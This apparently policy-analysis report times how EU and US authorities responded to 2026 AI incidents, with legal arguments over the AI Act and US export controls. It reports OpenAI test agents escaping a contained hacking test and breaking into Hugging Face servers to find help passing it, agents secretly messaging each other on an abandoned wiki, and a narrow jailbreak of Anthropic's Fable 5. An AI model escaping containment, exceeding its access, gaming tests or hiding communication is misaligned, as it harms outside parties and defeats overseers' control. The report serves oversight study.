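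The argument that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident starts from Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Küsters adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the duty to report under Article 55 is tied to market access. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. On this view, OpenAI's report to the AI Office was voluntary.

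In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. There are at least three arguments for a duty to report, some stronger than others.

Most obviously, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real, not simulated. MLex (2026) reports that it's unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was meant to be contained. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to gather reliable data. That definition fits an escape badly, because OpenAI didn't set out to run a trial on Hugging Face.

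A better argument depends on what counts as the same model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) counts as one model. If an internal model shares that run with a released one, the company has arguably already put it on the market, and the exclusion no longer applies. A model from a completely new run would still be exempt. Whether the AI Office hears about an escape would then depend on which pre-training run the model came from, a detail that is unrelated to the danger and known only to the developer.

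One could also argue that a company puts a model into service when it uses the model for its own daily work. A recital of the Act exempts purely internal uses, but only if they don't affect people's rights, and a break-in at another company does affect them. However, the Act's definition of putting into service covers systems rather than models and requires use in the EU, so the argument is a weak basis for a duty on a company that runs its tests in California.

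The code of practice avoids some of this. Companies that sign it promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, and OpenAI has signed. But the code is voluntary, and near misses still don't count as serious incidents.

According to MLex, lawmakers and legal experts have begun to ask whether the Act should cover models that are still in testing, where the earliest signs of a dangerous capability usually appear. But developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, so a broad duty to report it would overwhelm a small office and might make companies test less thoroughly. It seems better to require a report only when an unreleased model affects computers or people outside the company. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident but not ordinary laboratory work.

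Such a rule would give the AI Office more information but little more power to act. Withdrawing or restricting a model keeps it off the EU market, which wouldn't stop a company from testing a model it hasn't released. If the test is taking place in California, the governments that could order the company to stop are the state government and the US federal government.

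## How long European authorities took over AI incidents

The Commission gained its power to restrict dangerous models on 2 August 2026 and had not used it by 6 December, although several incidents that year gave it reason to consider doing so.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July break-in happened during tests of how well two OpenAI models could hack. One was the unreleased research model, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The tests ran with some safeguards off, in an environment meant to keep the models off the internet. Agents running on both models broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the platform's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

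The table counts days from the start of the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | −14 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity by test agents, and staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | −6 | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | −4 | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | −3 | Agents reach the public internet |
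| 11–13 July | 0–2 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | 8 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | 9 | OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face, tells the company and begins containment |
| 21 July | 10 | OpenAI tells the public |
| 2 August | 22 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | 44 | The AI Office sends developers its first formal requests for information |
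| 14 October | 95 | News breaks that OpenAI and Anthropic have received requests |
| 6 December | 148 | The Commission is still assessing their replies |

OpenAI took eight days to notice the break-in, but it had missed earlier chances to prevent it. After the alert on 27 June, the staff on call traced the activity to a test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They shut the service down, but the tests were running again two days later. In May, another team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the people in charge of incident response didn't realise the messages were significant. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It lost weeks at handovers between its own teams, much as the EU's networks lose time at handovers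 between countries.

Hugging Face was faster. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how the platform announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement. For the next three days, Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was, and OpenAI, which could have found out from its records, hadn't yet noticed anything wrong. If on 16 July a public authority had called the few developers with sufficiently capable models, it might have saved up to four days. If harm doubles every three days, saving four days would have cut the harm by about 60%.

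The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that almost everything known about the incident comes from the company responsible for it. However, Hugging Face published its own account before it knew who was behind the attack, and OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike validate its main findings.

### When the AI Office found out

Accounts of when the AI Office found out seem to conflict. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complaining that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But a Reuters story in ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), reports that Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them privately before making the incidents public.

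Both statements can be true if Benifei was speaking for Parliament, since a private message to the AI Office wouldn't have reached him. The officials had some reason to want to appear well informed two days before their new powers began. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which is critical of OpenAI, also states that the company reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office.

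The officials didn't say when the AI Office heard, but it was probably on 20 or 21 July, since OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its models were probably responsible and made its announcement the next day. That would be within two days of detection, well under the five days that the code of practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. Lawyers still dispute whether the Act required a report. It isn't clear whether the private message was the formal incident report or came before it.

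### What the Commission has done since

The reporting stage was therefore short, but the Commission's response has taken much longer. For 12 days after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission couldn't compel the company to do anything because its enforcement powers hadn't yet taken effect. It was in contact with both companies, and one official said it would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

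The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the office's approach up to then as very cooperative. The requests went to developers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models pose a systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether developers test their models in environments the models can't break out of, which suggests that the July incidents had shaped the questions.

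The date of the requests about the incidents themselves is less certain. Euronews reported the requests on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), citing that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged those documents insufficient. An informal approach can be the quickest way to get a company to restrict a model, but it seems to have been a slow way to get evidence in this case.

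The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An authority would need these basic facts in the first days of an emergency, and the Commission was still collecting them in the autumn. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

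By then, 138 days had passed since OpenAI's announcement. Opening a formal investigation would not restrict anything by itself, so the acting stage hasn't begun.

Uuk summarises an open letter from three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They urge EU leaders to make sure the Commission follows up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

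In the Commission's defence, there was no longer anything urgent to stop. The agents' last known action at Hugging Face was on 13 July, and OpenAI began containment on 20 July. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), a software-generated summary of news coverage, reports that OpenAI also halted development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks. Once an incident is over, it is better for an authority to investigate thoroughly than quickly, especially when the company may challenge the result in court.

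This defence is reasonable for Hugging Face, but it means the case is weak evidence of how the Commission would act in an emergency. If the agents had still been loose and the harm had doubled every three days, it would have grown about 26,000-fold between the start of the break-in and the first formal requests. The Commission would surely have moved faster in that situation, but nobody has seen it do so.

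### Anthropic's three intrusions

Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Reports by Reuters and The Next Web don't date the intrusions, so it's unclear how long Anthropic took to notice them. If its officials' account is right, the Commission knew about them before the public did. It has handled the case alongside OpenAI's. Formal requests became public 76 days after Anthropic's announcement, and by day 129 the Commission had ordered nothing.

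### Two cases that outsiders found

For about two months in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents used an abandoned German-language wiki to pass messages to each other, writing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and the story emerged in late August. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, at least 77 days after the agents stopped, assuming they continued no later than the last day of spring. TNW reports that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before saying anything, so part of the delay was in reporting the activity, not noticing it.

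On 7 September, TNW wrote that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving OpenAI's report on the wiki but wouldn't say when it arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI hadn't reported the wiki at all. Both outlets seem to rely on the same remarks, in which Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one may have misunderstood which incident he meant. Without the date, nobody outside the Commission can tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", the only deadline in the Act itself.

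The other case concerns RubyGems, an online registry where programmers download software packages. On 11 September independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. The report came 103 to 133 days after the event, depending on the date in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. By 18 September the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report.

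Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report serious incidents narrowly. That seems plausible, but the company has good legal grounds for doing so, because an incident counts as serious only if it leads to one of the harms listed in the law. OpenAI says RubyGems suffered none of them. The researchers and the company disagree about what the agents were trying to do, and the evidence is mostly in the company's records. On 16 September OpenAI announced an internal framework to speed up its reporting of such behaviour. That should help in cases its staff notice, but it would not have helped with the ones they missed.

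In both cases the AI Office depended on outsiders to find the problem. According to Mätzler, it has since opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models, which should bring in warnings from people other than the developer. But the wiki and RubyGems weren't involved as OpenAI customers, so the second channel might not have reached them.

### Access to Claude Mythos

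An authority can notice a dangerous capability before it causes harm only if it can test the model. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. European Commission officials met the company four or five times, but by 11 May they hadn't begun to discuss access to the model, according to Quartz (2026).

OpenAI took a different approach to its own cybersecurity model. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* describes a letter to the Commission and the member states from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments. IAPP reports that OpenAI also began contacting member states itself, and that Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament a week earlier.

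The AI Office and the outside experts who test models for it were still having trouble getting access to Mythos and some other advanced models in late July, The Next Web reported. This was at least 89 days after Anthropic introduced Mythos. Until 2 August, the AI Office could only ask for access.

The European Commission responded on 7 July by publishing its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. In it, the Commission promises to strengthen Europe's capacity to evaluate models before they reach the market. With ENISA, it will draw up a blueprint for secure access to advanced AI for cybersecurity work. It will also set up a platform where hospitals, energy companies and other critical organisations can test AI tools safely. The Commission encourages these organisations to use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and promises a competition for new security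 tools.

These measures should help Europe prepare, but the Commission's summary of the plan mentions no new power to act against a model and no response times. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the plan as mostly recommendations and noted that Brussels was relying on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos. Negotiating access would be the slowest part of an emergency response. An authority that asks for access only after an incident has to agree on terms, set up secure connections and learn how the model behaves while the harm grows.

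### PHP2Shell

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* that security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. The defenders seem to have found them before attackers did. But word leaked before the fixes were ready, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Within five days of the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation.

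There seems to be no public record of what the CSIRTs network or EU-CyCLONe did about PHP2Shell, which may have been the most widely shared software emergency of the year. They may have acted, since national teams exchange technical details in confidence, but the EU's part of the response can't be timed. The most important work was installing the fixes, which the owners of millions of websites had to do themselves. An authority could mainly have helped by telling the most exposed organisations to install them first.

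### Italy acting alone

National data protection authorities have moved much faster against AI companies than the AI Office has. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details to other users. OpenAI disclosed the leak on 24 March. On 30 March, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It announced the order the next day, and OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and no way to keep children out.

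The Garante acted quickly partly because an urgency rule let its president sign the order alone. The order would lapse unless the full board confirmed it at its next meeting, within 30 days. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI had made enough of them. The Garante didn't finish its investigation until December 2024, 21 months after the order.

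The Garante acted even faster on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular worldwide after its developer released a new model on 20 January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the companies behind it what personal data they collected and where they stored it, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The Garante rejected this, and on 30 January, two days after its request, it ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could reportedly still use the service through its website.

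These orders were based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. When a company has its main European office in one member state, that country's authority normally leads, and the others have to work through it. In urgent cases, Article 66 lets any national authority bypass this process and impose a provisional measure on its own territory for up to three months, if it immediately tells the other authorities, their joint board and the Commission why. It can then ask the board for an urgent binding decision, which the board should take within two weeks by simple majority.

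Norway, which applies the GDPR although it isn't in the EU, used this procedure to order a ban on Meta's personalised advertising in July 2023. After 105 days, the board extended the ban to all the countries that apply the GDPR. In May 2021, Hamburg's authority barred Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data, but two months later the board declined to extend the order because it saw no proof of urgency. The procedure therefore lets one authority act first and the others review its decision afterwards. In the Norwegian case, the wait for joint agreement didn't delay protection for Norwegians.

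Italy didn't need Article 66 in either of its cases, because neither company had an office in the EU at the time and no other authority could claim the lead. OpenAI has since made its Irish company responsible for European users, so a similar order against ChatGPT today would have to use Article 66. A company can therefore add to the procedure a national regulator must follow by making an EU office responsible for its European users. The AI Act appears to restrict national authorities further, with no equivalent of Article 66 for systems that only the AI Office supervises.

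Italy's speed also had drawbacks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ChatGPT block. Output then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing blocks increased. The order also protected only people in Italy. Other authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April 2023, but it took 406 days to publish a preliminary report. Berlin's data protection commissioner acted against DeepSeek's app only in June 2025, 148 days after Italy did.

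### Where the time went

The table compares the cases that have enough dates. For the AI Office, it counts to 6 December 2026.

| Case | Noticing | Reporting | From report to order | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 2 days at most | No order after 138 days | Deciding |
| Anthropic's intrusions | Unknown | Before the public announcement | No order after 129 days | Deciding |
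| German wiki | About two months or more | Date withheld | No order after 90 days | Noticing or deciding |
| RubyGems | 103 to 133 days | No formal report | No order after 86 days | Noticing |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Same day | 4 days | 6 days | Deciding |
| DeepSeek in Italy | 8 days after the new model's release | None needed | 2 days | Noticing |

The column on orders is somewhat unfair to the AI Office, because an order may not be the right response to an incident that is over. The column is better evidence of how long the Commission takes to collect facts. Anthropic's refusal or reluctance to share Mythos can't be timed this way, because there was no incident to measure from, but it delayed the authorities' chance to notice a danger early.

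Disagreement between governments doesn't seem to have caused any of these delays. No government had a veto over the requests for information, and none of the reports on the cases mentions governments arguing over them. Three other causes fit the evidence better. The companies saw the problems late or didn't consider them reportable. The AI Office at first relied on voluntary cooperation. And the Commission has reason to be careful about the Act's exemption for research and testing, because a company would probably raise that exemption first in court.

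Politics may also have affected the pace of these cases. Brussels has been trying to win American support for a global agreement on AI, which gives it a reason to avoid a quarrel over two American companies. But none of the reporting connects that effort to how long the cases took.

Joint decision-making did contribute to the delays earlier, when governments and Parliament wrote the Act. The date they chose for enforcement to begin accounts for 12 of the 138 days after OpenAI's announcement. It mattered far more for Mythos, because the AI Office had no right to demand access between April and August. Governments and Parliament also wrote the exemption that lawyers are now arguing about. A slow or ambiguous compromise between governments can therefore delay an authority years later, even when no government is involved in the authority's decision.

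Italy's decisions are weak evidence that the AI Office could have acted in days, because neither required anyone to test a model. The Garante could see for itself that ChatGPT had no age check, and DeepSeek's answer was itself a ground for action. The Commission would need to know what had failed before it could order OpenAI to change how it contains its research models, and it can learn that mainly from OpenAI. An authority can probably decide within days when the evidence is public, but should expect to take longer when the developer holds it.

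None of the agent incidents tested whether governments would cooperate to carry out an order, because the models ran on their developers' own computers and the developers could stop them.

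## How the United States acted in 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced two of the world's most capable AI models off the market about a day after the government heard of a problem. It acted without the consent of Congress, a court or any state. The European Commission did not yet have any power to restrict a model.

The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer networks. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

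### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a *jailbreak* (a way around the safeguards) for Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

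| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US institutions |
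| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic complied with the written order in under five hours. The 90-minute deadline that some accounts attribute to the order seems to have come from an earlier ultimatum, which the company let expire.

The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever that person lived. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for Americans as well.

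The response was very fast. Harm that doubles every three days would have grown by only about a quarter between Jassy's call and the order. But officials may have been partly prepared. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5.

### The government's reasons and the evidence

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. He called the order a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5.

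Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic. Weeks earlier, they had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China, and Anthropic cut off its access when the government asked. Press reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties.

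Anthropic replied on the night of the shutdown. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, all already known. Its later tests showed that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

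Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others could check it. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said the researchers had asked only the sort of questions that defenders ask. Two days after the order took effect, more than 80 security executives and experts urged the government to lift it.

The government's argument was better than the list of flaws suggests. An official told Axios that other models weren't comparable threats because they fell below the bar that Mythos had set. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos behind its safeguards, so a small hole in those safeguards could be a sign of larger ones, even if the first output to get through was harmless. Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, and that this jailbreak only got past blocks within that safety margin. No tester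 had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

Whether the government was right therefore depended on how much officials could infer about the rest of the safeguards from one narrow jailbreak. They could have tested this, because the Commerce Department has its own evaluators, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI later judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Nobody outside the government seems to know whether anyone consulted CAISI before the order.

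The earlier model of false alarms helps to show when a check would have been worthwhile. Suppose running Amazon's prompts on other models took half a day and the harm doubled every three days. The harm would have grown by about 12% during the check. If officials thought the threat was as likely to be real as not, acting at once was better only if the harm was already more than eight times the cost of the shutdown. If they were 90% sure the threat was real, the harm needed to be only about nine-tenths of that cost. The case for skipping the check was stronger if a single foreign intelligence service could do great damage with a few hours of access.

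Even then, officials could have ordered the shutdown first and tested the claim over the weekend. Instead, the controls lasted 18 days.

Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. The company's side says the 1 p.m. call came without details or earlier warning. It also says the company worked with the government to test Fable 5 before the release, and that officials approved it or at least didn't object.

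### Whether Commerce had the power

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, so one department could act in a day.

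The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 export control law that allows interim restrictions on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export rule that covers military intelligence users. An expert told Reuters that the department had never before used the power to impose interim restrictions under the 2018 law.

Lawyers disagree about whether someone who types a question to an AI model receives an export. The model's weights stay on the company's servers, and the user sees only an answer. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model doesn't reveal the technology behind it, and notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The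 department could reply that a rival can train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. The essay counters that skilled engineers can also reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the rules don't treat giving that software to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

The second legal ground also does not match the order, according to the essay. The rule concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the order also covered Canadians and Germans.

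Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis at least plausible. He argues that a model's answers may be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon, so a ban on all foreign use might be lawful if the safeguards were too weak to block such answers. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law didn't cover it. The letter also restricted the models themselves, not particular answers.

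An earlier legal memo, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, ranked export controls among the most promising tools the government already had, but concluded that existing law couldn't support a full system for licensing advanced models. Officials issued the June order quickly partly because they applied a law written for other purposes. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, so no judge examined it before it took effect. A company that went to court at once might have won a temporary ruling, and the order might then have ended within days.

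### Customers, states and allies

Fable 5's users lost access without notice. One of them, Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, told a court that the loss of access was eroding its viability, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

The order also cut off the UK AI Security Institute (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so an ally could no longer check the danger that the order was meant to contain.

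The American states, including California, where Anthropic is based, had no part in the decision either. The order also affected other countries, because export controls apply to allies unless officials make exceptions. When the department allowed Mythos 5 to return on 26 June, it approved only US institutions, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes as major companies and government agencies. At the end of June, Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its international partners.

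Only the same department had to agree to lift the order, but this still took weeks because the two sides had no standard for deciding when the problem was fixed. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. By 16 June the talks had stalled. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

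Lutnick confirmed on X that the controls had ended, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a review of the summer by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that he gave no criteria for doing so.

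Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score near the bottom on the first measure. The scale could shorten the next dispute, but the companies drafting it have an interest in a high threshold for government action.

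### Lawsuits and questions from Congress

Legion sued the government on 23 June. It argues that no law authorises the order, and that Congress must clearly approve a policy of such importance. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs. No court seems to have publicly ruled on Legion's case yet. The government can argue that the case became pointless when the controls ended, and Legion can reply that Lutnick kept the right to bring them back.

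Separate lawsuits concern the Pentagon, which labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The government was expected to fight the ruling, and a narrower case was still before an appeals court in Washington.

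Lin didn't rule on the export order, but her decision makes it harder to assume that officials acted in June only on the technical evidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly welcomed the order as proof that he was right to cut ties with Anthropic. When several governments share a decision, one minister's quarrel with a company matters less, because the other governments have to be persuaded too.

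On 18 June, while the models were still offline, Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) and requested answers by 26 June. They asked who had tested the claim, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

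On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick, Bessent and other senior officials. They asked what standards the government applies, which agency decides and how a company can appeal, and they gave the administration 30 days to reply. The administration doesn't seem to have published a reply. The senators also cited OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face as a reason the government should not be passive. No order like the one in June has become public in that case, but there was less need for one because Hugging Face had begun to contain the intrusion before it learned that OpenAI was responsible.

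### Voluntary review and state deadlines

The June order conflicted with a policy only ten days old. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review, in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. He expressly ruled out any mandatory licence. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials said that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. But that order gave agencies until 1 August to work out the review, and Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The deadline passed without public confirmation that the review was ready.

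In practice, developers now have strong reasons to volunteer. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a licensing regime in all but name. This arrangement may give the government earlier warning, but it also lets officials delay a model without justifying the decision in writing.

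The states have concentrated on incident reporting. California's law on advanced models, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, with a 24-hour limit when danger is imminent. The office can pass reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. New York's 72-hour limit takes effect in January 2027. Neither state's law gives officials an emergency power to withdraw a model.

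Neither deadline would have helped in June, because nobody had been harmed. The government learned of the jailbreak because a chief executive happened to be on the phone with the White House. A formal reporting channel with a low threshold would be more reliable and would reduce the advantage of companies with access to cabinet members.

Some federal politicians want to override the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law that would suspend state safety laws on the most advanced models for three years. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish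 safety information and accept independent checks. If Congress overrode the state laws without setting its own deadline for incident reports, the country would lose its only fixed deadlines for reporting AI incidents.

The November elections make a deal on these terms less predictable. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, when any unfinished bill lapses. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Committees could then compel answers to questions like those the senators asked in August. The newsletter Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says strong AI legislation is much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

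### The cryptography findings of December

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, reported that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while it was testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

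Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their switch to those standards. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the NSA. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

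The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, a pause by two American developers would gain little time, and defenders would know less about what to protect.

Allies fared somewhat better than they had in June. The US government briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). It isn't clear whether the US also briefed EU governments. The AI Act probably didn't oblige the companies to tell the AI Office, since they hadn't released the models and none of the harms listed in the Act had occurred.

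Banks, hospitals, phone makers and governments each have to replace their own weak cryptography, so an order to one company can't fix the problem the way it switched off Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, and EU governments agreed in 2025 to protect critical infrastructure by the end of 2030. Those that want to move faster need to know which algorithms are weak so they can tell their hospitals and banks what to replace first.

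## Emergency powers that could work across levels

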